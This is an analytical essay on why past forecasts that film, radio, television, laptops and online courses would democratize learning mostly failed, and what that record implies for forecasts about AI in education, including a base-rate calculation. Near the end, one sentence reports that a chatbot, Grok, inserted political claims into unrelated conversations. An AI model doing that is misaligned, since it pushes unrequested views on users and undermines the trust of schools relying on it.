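Forecasters often assumed that people who could use a medium to learn would do so. This mistake fits the radio courses, airborne lessons and free online courses, which could reach far more people than wanted them. It also fits telecenters, the public computer rooms that governments, companies and charities opened in poor communities. Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, reports that supporters wanted one in each of India's 640,000 villages. One Indian farmer saved more than $100 when a video call to an agricultural expert rescued his okra crop. But most telecenters couldn't cover their running costs, typically over $100 a month, and many closed within months or years. Their customers were often educated young men who came to play games and watch films.

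The same mistake explains much less about film, because most American schools had no projector. It doesn't explain the result in Peru either, where pupils used their laptops a great deal and still learned no more mathematics. Low uptake identifies the step at which a project failed but doesn't explain why people stayed away.

In Nicaragua and Mexico, lessons were part of the school day, so uptake did not depend much on each pupil's enthusiasm. But young children watching Sesame Street could wander off, so its producers worked hard to find out what held their attention.

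### Schooling and the knowledge gap

People with more schooling may get more out of a new medium. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis, which holds that as the mass media carry more information, people of higher social status acquire it faster, so the gap in knowledge tends to widen. The gap can widen even when everyone learns something, as long as people of higher status learn more.

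Tichenor and colleagues cited polls asking Americans whether people would reach the moon in the foreseeable future. Between 1949 and 1965, the share of college-educated people who thought so rose from under 20% to over 80%. Among people with only a grade-school education, it had reached just 38% by 1965. Tichenor and colleagues also used a 1959 newspaper strike. After a week without their newspapers, college-educated residents of one community outscored those with a high-school education by an average of 0.44 questions on an 11-question test of current events. In a nearby community that still had its newspaper, the difference was 1.08. The hypothesis predicts a smaller gap without newspapers, but nobody had tested either community before the strike, and the one without a strike was better off.

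Tichenor and colleagues gave several reasons for the pattern. Educated people read better, already know more about the subject, discuss it with more people and are more likely to look for information about it. Newspapers also wrote mainly for them.

Later research mostly supports the hypothesis. Lind and Boomgaarden, in *What we do and don't know*, combined studies published between 1966 and 2018 and found that more media information widened the knowledge gap between people with more and less education. The link between education and knowledge held only for topics that were not politically disputed. Critics have complained that researchers never defined "knowledge" precisely enough, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap* (2026).

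Free online courses fit the pattern. In *Democratizing Education?*, Hansen and Reich (2015) studied 164,198 Americans who took part in 68 Harvard and MIT courses and used their addresses to look up the typical income in their neighbourhoods. It averaged $69,641, about $12,000 above the national figure. For participants aged 13 to 17, the difference was about $23,000. Teenagers with a college-educated parent also had 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate. So the better-off were more likely both to start a free course and to finish it. These figures don't measure how much the courses improved anyone's education.

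The knowledge gap hypothesis fits Nicaragua and Telesecundaria badly. But Tichenor and colleagues were writing about public affairs and science news, which people can ignore more easily than a classroom lesson. They also suspected that television might be a "knowledge leveler," because less educated people watched it too, but Lind and Boomgaarden's results suggest that television maintained the gap.

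### Does technology only amplify?

Toyama argues more broadly that technology multiplies what people and institutions already intend and are able to do, and cannot substitute for intentions or abilities they lack. If he is right, better-off people gain more because they have better access to the technology, more skill in using it, and more reason to expect that effort will bring results.

Whether a tool multiplies learning or adds to it makes a large difference to inequality. Suppose pupils in a strong school learn 10 points' worth of mathematics a year and pupils in a weak one learn 4. A tool that adds 3 points in both schools leaves the gap at 6. A tool that raises learning by half in both takes the strong school to 15 and the weak one to 6, so the gap grows to 9, but pupils in the strong school still learn two and a half times as much as the others. For the rich to gain proportionately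 more, as Toyama expects, they must also have better access to the tool or use it better.

Toyama cites research by Mark Warschauer, who found that computers could improve well-run schools with strong teachers but did nothing for struggling schools, or made them worse. Peru's laptop program fits this account, since teachers there had little guidance on how to use the laptops. So does the distribution of relief money in the 1930s, when counties where fewer people could read received less.

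The Nicaraguan radio lessons are the hardest case for Toyama's theory. The voice on the radio did much of the explaining, and rural pupils narrowed the gap with urban ones. Toyama could reply that the lesson designers and classroom teachers supplied the missing ability, but the designers' ability reached the classroom by radio, which is very close to what the early forecasters had hoped for. If every success is taken as proof that the necessary ability was already there, the theory can't be disproved. To test it, researchers would have to measure what schools can do before the technology arrives and then see which ones gain.

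### Who paid

The people who pay for a medium can change its purpose. American universities lost their evening radio hours once sponsors wanted those hours, and most Hollywood producers did not make films for schools because they expected to earn too little from them. The online course companies planned to attract people whom universities did not reach, and to support themselves with fees from those who bought certificates. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente argue that this failed because too few new learners kept coming back, so the companies turned to people who could afford a master's degree.

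Public funding protected several of the successful projects but did not guarantee success. The governments of Peru and American Samoa controlled their projects, and there is no good evidence that either improved learning. Some projects that relied on private money also worked. Georgia Tech charges tuition and still reached people who would not otherwise have studied. Desmos, a free graphing calculator for computers and phones, charged testing companies and publishers, who had no reason to keep pupils away from it. Commercial radio, funded by advertising, informed voters in the 1930s. Who pays seems to matter most when the payer wants a different audience from the one the forecast promised to help.

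### Machines that fit the school

Cuban argued that teachers adopt machines that help with work they have already decided to do. He thought the textbook and the chalkboard were hard to improve on because they were simple and useful in almost any classroom situation. Tyack and Hansot list other simple tools that lasted, including cheap paper, globes, ballpoint pens and pocket calculators.

In a lecture at MIT, Reich (2024) called a related problem the "curse of the familiar." Quizlet, which puts flashcards on a screen, may be the most widely used educational software in American secondary schools, because everyone already knows how to use a flashcard. But better flashcards can improve a school only so much. A new kind of tool may require a new timetable, curriculum and way of grading, and pupils can be as reluctant to change as teachers. Some would rather keep the tasks on which they know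 how to get an A.

Reich thinks designers can escape the curse by starting with something familiar. Desmos began as a replacement for a calculator that cost around $100, and then it let pupils move a slider and watch a graph change. He also thinks designers need to help teachers learn from each other, because teachers usually say they learned new methods from colleagues.

Schools have reasons for their caution. In the interview *The dubious promise of educational technologies*, Cuban and Jandrić (2015) discuss a well-known theory of how innovations spread that calls slow adopters "laggards." Cuban objects that teachers may be right to refuse a device. He adds that schools also look after children and teach them to live with other people, so a machine that only delivers lessons can't replace schools.

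This explanation fits film, Hagerstown and the decline of television in Samoa, but it is less relevant to people studying at home. Telesecundaria avoided the problem because the Mexican government was opening new schools and could plan the whole day around the broadcasts. Nicaragua's project is more impressive in this respect because it put a new kind of lesson into existing classes.

### When people can change the channel

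At home, people can choose entertainment over learning. They had less choice when American television offered only a few channels, which all showed news in the early evening. Many people decided to watch television before choosing a programme. In a survey from the early 1970s, 40% said they watched programmes because the set was already on that channel or because someone else wanted to see them. People who would have preferred a comedy therefore sat through some news and learned a little about politics. Cable television and the internet let them watch entertainment instead.

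In *News vs. Entertainment*, Prior (2005) tested whether greater media choice widened gaps in political knowledge. He surveyed 2,358 Americans in 2002 and questioned 1,650 of them again in 2003. Respondents chose their favourites from ten kinds of programme. Only 5% put news first, and half left it out of their top four but did not say they disliked it.

Among people with neither cable nor home internet access, liking news made little difference to how much they knew about politics a year later. Among people with both, those who liked news best knew about 27% more than those who disliked it. The difference between the most and least educated was only about 9%.

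Prior controlled for what people knew in the first survey, which makes it less likely that knowledge produced the taste for news. But education probably has most of its effect before adulthood, so it had already shaped answers to the first survey, and the 9% understates how much education matters. People also chose whether to buy cable, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

Voting followed a similar pattern. Among people who ranked news in their top three, the estimated chance of voting was about 65% without cable and internet and 82% with them. Among those who were indifferent to news or disliked it, the chance was 69% without them and 64% with them. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, which may be why Americans' average political knowledge hardly changed while the supply of news grew enormously.

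Prior's view of early television as a leveller and Gentzkow's finding that it reduced turnout seem to conflict, but both could be right. Television may have taught uninterested viewers some national news while drawing other people away from newspapers that covered local candidates.

The theory fits the evidence less well outside the United States. *Increased Media Choice and Political Knowledge Gaps* (Haugsgjerd, Hesstvedt and Karlsen, 2021) examined 18 democracies between 1996 and 2015, as the share of people who used the internet daily rose from 7% to more than 80%. In most of these countries, political knowledge did not become more unequal, and in France and Germany it became more equal. The United States was a partial exception. Americans who knew least became worse at placing the parties from left to right, but the gap on factual questions did not grow.

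Haugsgjerd and colleagues suggest that people still come across news by accident, especially on social media. Their results may not hold today, because video on demand was still developing during much of the period they covered. People may also learn little from the news they see this way. *Do people learn about politics on social media?*, an analysis of 76 studies with 442,136 participants, found no evidence of political learning in the observational studies.

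Competition from entertainment helps explain why the radio courses, the telecenters and American television fell short of the forecasts. It also suggests why broadcasts to classrooms often did better than lectures to homes. It can't explain why many schools made so little use of film and television, since their pupils were a captive audience.

### The same medium in other hands

People who predicted that a new medium would improve democracy usually imagined citizens using it and forgot that a dictator could use it too. The Nazis took over a national radio system that was already working, and China's censors learned to let people complain online without letting them organize. In the American South, some officials used educational television to defend segregated schools. Toyama quotes the internet scholar Philip Agre, who wrote that "the Internet changes nothing on its own, but it can amplify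 existing forces." In politics, those forces include people who want less democracy.

This explains Germany, and to some extent Coughlin, but it doesn't explain what happened in schools or why turnout fell in America. The networks filled the evening with comedies to attract viewers and had no plan to keep anyone from voting. We also shouldn't count every populist who gained votes from mobile internet as an enemy of democracy. The southern stations for black listeners show that a medium can also help people whom a government has shut out, particularly when a movement is ready to organize them.

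### What the forecasters had to sell

Many forecasters stood to gain if people believed them. Edison sold projectors, Harbord ran a radio company, and Negroponte needed governments to order laptops by the million. Benjamin Darrow, a founder of the Ohio School of the Air, said in 1932 that radio would "make universally available the services of the finest teachers," as Hansen and Reich report. In 1961 the Ford Foundation, which was paying for much of the instructional television of the time, promised that it would give poor students better instruction than they might otherwise receive. Tyack and Hansot note that university specialists in audio-visual teaching also had a stake, since their careers depended on the machines. They also noticed that enthusiasm rose when people worried about teachers, costs or foreign rivals and wanted a quick solution.

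These interests help explain why the forecasts were so broad. To justify an order for a million laptops, a forecast had to promise benefits to far more than a few thousand children. But a forecaster with a stake in the outcome can still be right. Darrow also called radio an assistant teacher, and that modest description fits the Wisconsin broadcasts well.

People with nothing to sell did only somewhat better. Jack Woodford expected radio to disappear, though his complaint about advertisers was fair. In 1984 Seymour Papert, who believed deeply in teaching children to program, predicted, "There won't be schools in the future." Two years later Cuban predicted that computers would seldom take up more than 10% of teaching time in elementary schools and no more than 5% in secondary schools. He later told Jandrić that he had been wrong, since he guessed that over 30% of teachers by then used digital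 devices at least once a week. But that figure is a share of teachers rather than of teaching time, so it doesn't show whether his forecast was wrong. He still thought he had been right to predict that teachers would mostly use computers in traditional ways.

Woodford and Cuban both predicted how people would use a machine more accurately than how widely it would spread. Two examples don't prove much, but sceptics may tend to misjudge the spread, just as enthusiasts tend to assume that everyone with a machine will use it to learn.

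### The case that failure is overstated

Some critics think the sceptics have gone too far. Education Next's review of a book by Reich, for example, is titled *Effort to Debunk Education Technology Falters by Overstating Its Own Case*. A reply to Toyama in the Boston Review argues that "what matters is hits and runs rather than the batting average." Most new products fail even in Silicon Valley, and one success like the iPhone makes up for several failures. This is a good argument for trying many things, since Telesecundaria's benefits alone could outweigh a large number of failed pilots, but it doesn't justify buying the same laptop for a whole country before anyone has tested it.

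Tests and certificates also don't measure some benefits, such as those to people who followed radio or online courses without wanting credit, or the $100 that a free calculator can save a family. Toyama himself accepts that internet access in American public libraries has helped people on low incomes. In Communications of the ACM, he also credits M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, with raising incomes in some rural areas, because migrants in the cities send money home more often.

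Other gains take a long time to appear. Children who watched Sesame Street in 1969 were middle-aged before economists found good evidence that it had helped them, and Telesecundaria raised its students' pay only years after the lessons. But waiting doesn't always reveal a benefit, as in Peru, where exam results had still not improved years after the laptops arrived.

These replies are strong evidence that the new media did some good, but much weaker support for the forecast that they would democratize education. Hansen and Reich distinguish a "rising tide," in which everyone gains but the gap widens, from "closing gaps." If better-off people also do more of the informal learning that nobody measures, counting it would increase both the total benefit and the gap.

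## How far the record should lower trust in forecasts about AI

A simple argument runs from the failures of film, radio and online courses to the likely failure of AI. DLC, a membership group for people who work in digital learning, gave the barest version early in 2023. According to DLC's *Will AI transform education?*, people have predicted for at least 100 years that a new technology would transform education, and so far they have been "100% wrong." Widened to include civic life, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

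1. For a century, forecasters have promised that a new medium would spread learning to everyone or strengthen democracy.
2. Nearly all of the broad forecasts failed.
3. Today's forecasts about AI resemble them in the ways that matter.
4. Therefore today's forecasts will probably fail too.

In Second Breakfast's *The Broken Record*, Audrey Watters calls the odds of an AI tutor revolution "non-existent." Past failures alone can't show that, since every attempt at powered flight failed until one worked. But Watters also quotes the educator Dan Meyer, who thinks machines disappoint because people need other people to help them do hard things. Researchers can test that explanation directly.

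Justin Reich draws a milder conclusion in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All (with Justin Reich)* (2026). He expects AI to bring modest gains, mostly to affluent pupils, and thinks anything that works well will probably take 10 or 20 years to develop.

### Were the failures picked because they failed?

Premise 2 may look stronger than it is because of selection bias, the distortion that arises when people choose cases for reasons related to their outcomes. For example, Edison's failed forecast about textbooks became far more famous than his accurate one about supplementing print.

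People also misremember forecasts in ways that make them seem to have failed. Reich told his interviewer that Sebastian Thrun had expected only 50 universities to be left in 10 years. Thrun had said 10 institutions in 50 years. By swapping the numbers, Reich turned a forecast for 2062 into one that has already failed.

The record also depends on its starting date. Counting forecasts only from film onward leaves out the blackboard. An admirer exaggerated its benefits in 1841, but nearly every school did go on to use it.

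Researchers can avoid much of this bias by collecting forecasts first and judging them afterwards. The surveys of internet experts about 2020 did so, but yielded only eight checked forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 predictions about warfare in 2020, taken from publications from the 1990s, for example that robot vehicles would serve as scouts. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

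This record is far better than a century of failure, but the scoring was generous. A prediction counted as true if anyone in a technologically developed country had a tested system by the deadline, even if no army used it. Kott and Perconti cite a stricter study by Fye and colleagues, in which a 20-year forecast succeeded only if the event happened within six years of the predicted date. Only 14% of the forecasts made 11 or more years ahead met that kind of standard.

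Kott and Perconti recommend scoring whether a technology is ready, because its adoption and impact are harder to judge. By that standard, Edison's school projector and Negroponte's laptop would both count as successes, since both machines worked. Their study is therefore a good reason to take forecasts of AI's capabilities seriously, but it offers much less support for forecasts about who will benefit.

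Selection bias also barely weakens the best evidence on individual projects. In Peru a lottery decided which schools received laptops, and the pupils' test scores don't depend on which forecasts people quote. The bias mainly affects how many failures we count, so we can be more confident about why particular projects failed than about how often projects fail.

### When sceptics and alarmists were wrong

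If failed forecasts should lower trust in enthusiasts, they should also lower trust in sceptics. Larry Cuban, a sceptic who has been unusually open about his errors, told Jandrić that his 1986 forecast of light computer use in schools had "died a quiet death" and that he had "only a 50% average" as a forecaster (Cuban and Jandrić). He had expected pupils to leave class for half an hour or so to use a computer lab. In *Few Americans Question Use of Computers in Classroom Lessons*, Cuban now compares devices to electricity and water, which people buy without asking for proof that they work. He says the devices' effect on learning is still "largely unknown."

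Cuban's next forecast was more accurate. In *Predictions about Technology in K-12 and Higher Education for 2025*, he wrote in 2014 that tablets, laptops and online tests would keep spreading, but that schools would still group children by age and teachers would still lead most lessons. Both predictions held up. He reasoned that "access does not dictate use," and this time he did not assume that access would stay low.

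Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist and computer security expert, was badly wrong when he ridiculed online shopping and said that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. He wrote this in Newsweek in 1995, the year Amazon opened. Quartz reports that Stoll later called the article a "howler," and suggests that he had treated the clumsy internet of 1995 as if it would never improve. But Stoll was right when he wrote that no CD-ROM could take the place of a competent teacher.

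People have underestimated AI in the same way. In 2022 a tournament asked experts and "superforecasters," people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, to predict future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

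Surprises of this kind have continued. In spring 2026, experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Less than three weeks later, a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

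Enthusiasts have predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than its effects. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were close on most tests of ability. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual total was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

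Fears about new media also have a poor record. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, a paediatrician who studied hundreds of American children and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency. His work helped bring in restrictions on comics, but teenage aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on television and video games.

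Orben describes a cycle in which the public becomes worried, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start over because they have no general theory. By the time they have useful results, a newer technology has arrived. She also argues that extreme hopes and extreme fears both assume a technology affects everyone in the same way, however they use it. The record should therefore lower trust both in sweeping predictions that AI will ruin education and in predictions that AI will transform it.

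Some fears about media have been justified. Nazi radio did great harm, and Father Coughlin moved votes. Orben does not dismiss the risks either. The University of Cambridge reports that she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell now think research on digital harms, including those from AI, is too slow to let governments hold companies to account.

### Whether AI differs in kind

Premise 3 is the hardest to defend because AI, unlike film, radio and television, responds to each learner, can do work itself, and improves within months.

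Earlier machines also responded to the learner. In 1924 the psychologist Sidney Pressey built an "Automatic Teacher" that asked multiple-choice questions and recorded the answers, and B. F. Skinner developed a teaching machine three decades later. The MIT Press Reader's *Can the Classroom Ever Be Automated?* explains that such machines gave instant feedback and let students work at their own pace. But they could handle only questions prepared in advance. A chatbot can answer a question nobody anticipated and look for the mistake in a pupil's reasoning, which is much closer to what a human tutor does.

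AI's ability to do work is a bigger break with the past. A radio talk could tell a farmer that relief money existed, while an AI agent could find the form and fill it in. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that completes online forms, updates customer records and carries out research. On a test of computer use, the model succeeded at 72.6% of tasks in about 40 minutes each, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for OpenAI's previous model. This could greatly help someone trying to claim a benefit, but pupils can also use it to do their homework and avoid learning.

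AI is improving faster than any of the earlier media did. Sound films had existed for years before most school projectors could play them. By contrast, the research group METR finds that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The length of those tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026), adds that the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

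METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program using one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight.

The models are still weaker at work that calls for judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Teaching also takes judgment, for example to tell whether a silent pupil is thinking or has given up. At the current pace of progress, this gap may not last long.

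These abilities remove some of the reasons earlier projects failed. Radio lecturers could not tell whether anyone had understood them, and online courses with thousands of students could not give each student expert help. AI can now check students' understanding and give each of them expert help at a low price, and trials of AI tutors show that students can learn a lot when they use them properly.

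So far there is little evidence that a machine can keep reluctant pupils working without an adult nearby. Reich says that designers have long built help buttons into learning software, but that strong pupils press them and the pupils who most need help do not. Khanmigo had the same problem. Reich also thinks most pupils care much more about their teacher and classmates than about the subject. Future AI tutors may do better, because they could notice that a pupil has stopped working and step in without being asked.

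When people tell Reich that AI is completely different, he replies that smartphones gave teenagers access to most of the world's information and did little for their education, or perhaps harmed it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks access to information is enough to improve education. It is a weaker answer to the claim that AI gives good feedback, because access to information doesn't give students feedback on their work.

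It is also unclear who will pay for AI in schools over time. *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* (Singer, 2026) reports that Microsoft has promised AI software and training for over 200,000 learners and teachers in the United Arab Emirates, and that a financial company in Kazakhstan has arranged for 165,000 educators to use a version of ChatGPT. Someone will have to keep paying after these announcements. Reich's worst case is that schools buy the software, hire people to manage it, and get gains too small to justify the cost.

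Control may be a bigger problem with AI than with older media. A teacher could watch a film before showing it, and the film wouldn't change. An AI company can change how its tutor behaves in every classroom overnight. Singer also reports that xAI is to develop a tutoring system with El Salvador. The company's chatbot, Grok, has already inserted political claims into unrelated conversations.

### A rough calculation

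A base rate is the share of past cases that turned out a given way, and the set of cases is called the reference class. Suppose the class consists of seven broad forecasts:

- film would replace textbooks
- radio would bring university education to the whole country
- radio would make voters informed and logical
- television would give every pupil the best teachers at lower cost
- cheap laptops would let the world's poorest children teach themselves
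- free online courses would educate a billion people
- the internet would give everyone an equal voice and improve public debate

Counting all seven as failures is a little harsh, since nobody set a deadline for the billion students.

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will succeed as (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes in *n* past cases. It assumes that, before seeing any cases, we would consider every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, so a run of failures never produces an estimate of zero. With no successes in seven cases, the estimate is 1/9, or about 11%.

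We can then add what we know about AI itself. Suppose the evidence from trials and capability tests is three times as likely if a broad forecast about AI is true as if it is false, say 90% versus 30%. Out of 90 forecasts with an 11% chance of being true, 10 would be true and 80 false. We would see such evidence for 9 of the true ones (90% of 10) and 24 of the false ones (30% of 80). So 9 of the 33 forecasts with such evidence would be true, or 27%.

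The factor of three is only an illustration, but whatever factor we use should not be very large, because we would also expect to see impressive machines and successful short trials if AI tutors worked well and most pupils ignored them. Pupils learned from television in hundreds of comparisons, for example, but schools still hardly used it.

The choice of cases matters even more. Nicaragua's radio lessons, Sesame Street, Telesecundaria and Georgia Tech's online degree were targeted projects that worked, and including them brings the record to four successes in eleven cases.

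| Cases counted | Successes | Estimate from the rule | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven broad forecasts | 0 of 7 | 1/9 = 11% | 27% |
| The same, with radio's effect on voters counted as a success | 1 of 7 | 2/9 = 22% | 46% |
| Seven broad forecasts and four targeted successes | 4 of 11 | 5/13 = 38% | 65% |
| The same, plus airborne television and American Samoa | 4 of 13 | 5/15 = 33% | 60% |

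Adding four successes raises the estimate from 11% to 38%, while the evidence about AI raises it only from 11% to 27%. Adding only the targeted projects that worked would be unfair, so the last row also includes two that fell short. Even the second row is defensible, because radio did inform voters without making them logical.

Laplace's rule also assumes the cases are independent, and they are not. Most of the forecasts concerned American schools or voters. The Ford Foundation paid for much of Hagerstown's television, the airborne lessons and part of Sesame Street. President Johnson's praise for Samoa led to American money for television in El Salvador. If the seven failures had only two separate causes, it might be fairer to count them as two cases, which would raise the estimate to 1/4, or 25%.

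The record can also be more relevant to AI when past failures share a cause. If film, television and online courses all disappointed because few people push themselves to learn alone, and that is still true, then AI faces the same obstacle, even if those failures amount to only a few independent cases. Asking which causes remain is therefore more useful than counting failures.

The wording of a forecast can help in choosing its reference class, although no formula can make the choice. A promise that a chatbot will tutor every child on Earth belongs with the seven broad forecasts. A plan to give struggling pupils supervised practice in one subject is more like the Nicaraguan lessons and should start with a much higher estimate, even if it uses the same chatbot. A low estimate for the broad promise is still consistent with AI helping many people.

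Reich offers a different reference class. In an essay reprinted by AM 920 The Answer as *What past education technology failures can teach us*, he writes that he has never found a school system that adopted a new digital technology quickly and saw lasting benefits for its students. This excludes Nicaragua and Telesecundaria because it covers only digital technologies adopted quickly. That restriction is reasonable for deciding whether a district should rush to buy AI, but less reasonable for judging whether AI can ever help poor pupils.

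### Which forecasts the record bears on

The record is most relevant to forecasts that AI will bring wide benefits through schools and politics, because these depend on millions of people changing what they do. It has little bearing on forecasts of scientific discovery, because a few hundred researchers can find a new drug with AI, and patients can benefit from the drug without using AI themselves.

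A base rate for medical forecasts would have to come from past medical forecasts. Kott and Perconti cite a small set of 18 predictions about mental health care made in 1981, 13 of which had proved correct by 2011. They also cite a study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Neither figure fits forecasts about AI in medicine well, because these depend on both software and slow physical work such as clinical trials.

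The record becomes relevant again once a discovery has to reach people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives experts' predictions of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would make the main difference soon, because most of these deaths reflect poverty and weak health systems. A clinic that can't afford a cure has the same kind of access problem as a school that had no projector.

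The same survey suggests that rapid progress could bring large but uneven gains. Experts expected growth in rich economies to rise from about 2% a year to 5% by 2050, while growth in poorer economies would rise from 4.4% in 2025 to only about 6%. Poorer countries would still grow faster, but by about 1 percentage point instead of more than 2, so they would catch up more slowly. Forecasters also expected average life satisfaction worldwide to be no higher than about 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 10 by 2040, compared with 5.44 in 2025.

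### What a credible forecast must state

The forecast about disease deaths is a good model in several respects. It specifies a date, a population (the whole world) and an outcome that health agencies already count, and it gives different numbers for slow and rapid AI progress. However, it omits who will pay for the treatments and who will control the AI.

Many forecasts leave out the details needed to check them. In the spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. The survey measured how people felt about AI, but nobody will be able to say in 2046 who was right, because the question did not define a positive effect.

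A forecast with a deadline can still test for the wrong thing. DLC's *Three AI-in-education predictions* (2023) gave three signs to look for within three years, and said that if none or only one appeared, AI was probably not transforming education, or was doing so slowly at best. Few forecasters say in advance what would prove them wrong. But one of the signs was evidence that students were comfortable talking to chatbots, which they can be without learning anything.

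A credible forecast of broad benefit therefore has to state five things:

- Outcome: what will change, by how much, and compared with what?
- Population: who will gain, and will worse-off people gain more than others?
- Date: when can we check?
- Payer: who will cover the cost once grants and free trials end?
- Control: who can change the system, inspect it or switch it off?

The first three let us score the forecast, and the other two help us judge in advance whether it is likely to come true. The airborne television project's planners could describe its audience and lessons in detail, but they never found enough schools willing to pay. German radio reached a large audience, but its political effect reversed within weeks when the government changed.

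A forecast about AI tutors that met this standard might read as follows. By June 2030, low-income pupils in a named school district who have an AI tutor will score at least 0.15 standard deviations higher on a supervised mathematics exam than similar pupils assigned by lottery to ordinary lessons, and better-off pupils will gain less. The district will pay $30 per pupil each year from its regular budget, and its own staff will approve any change in how the tutor behaves. This is far less ambitious than a personal tutor for every student on the planet, but the district would know by autumn 2030 whether the forecast had come true.
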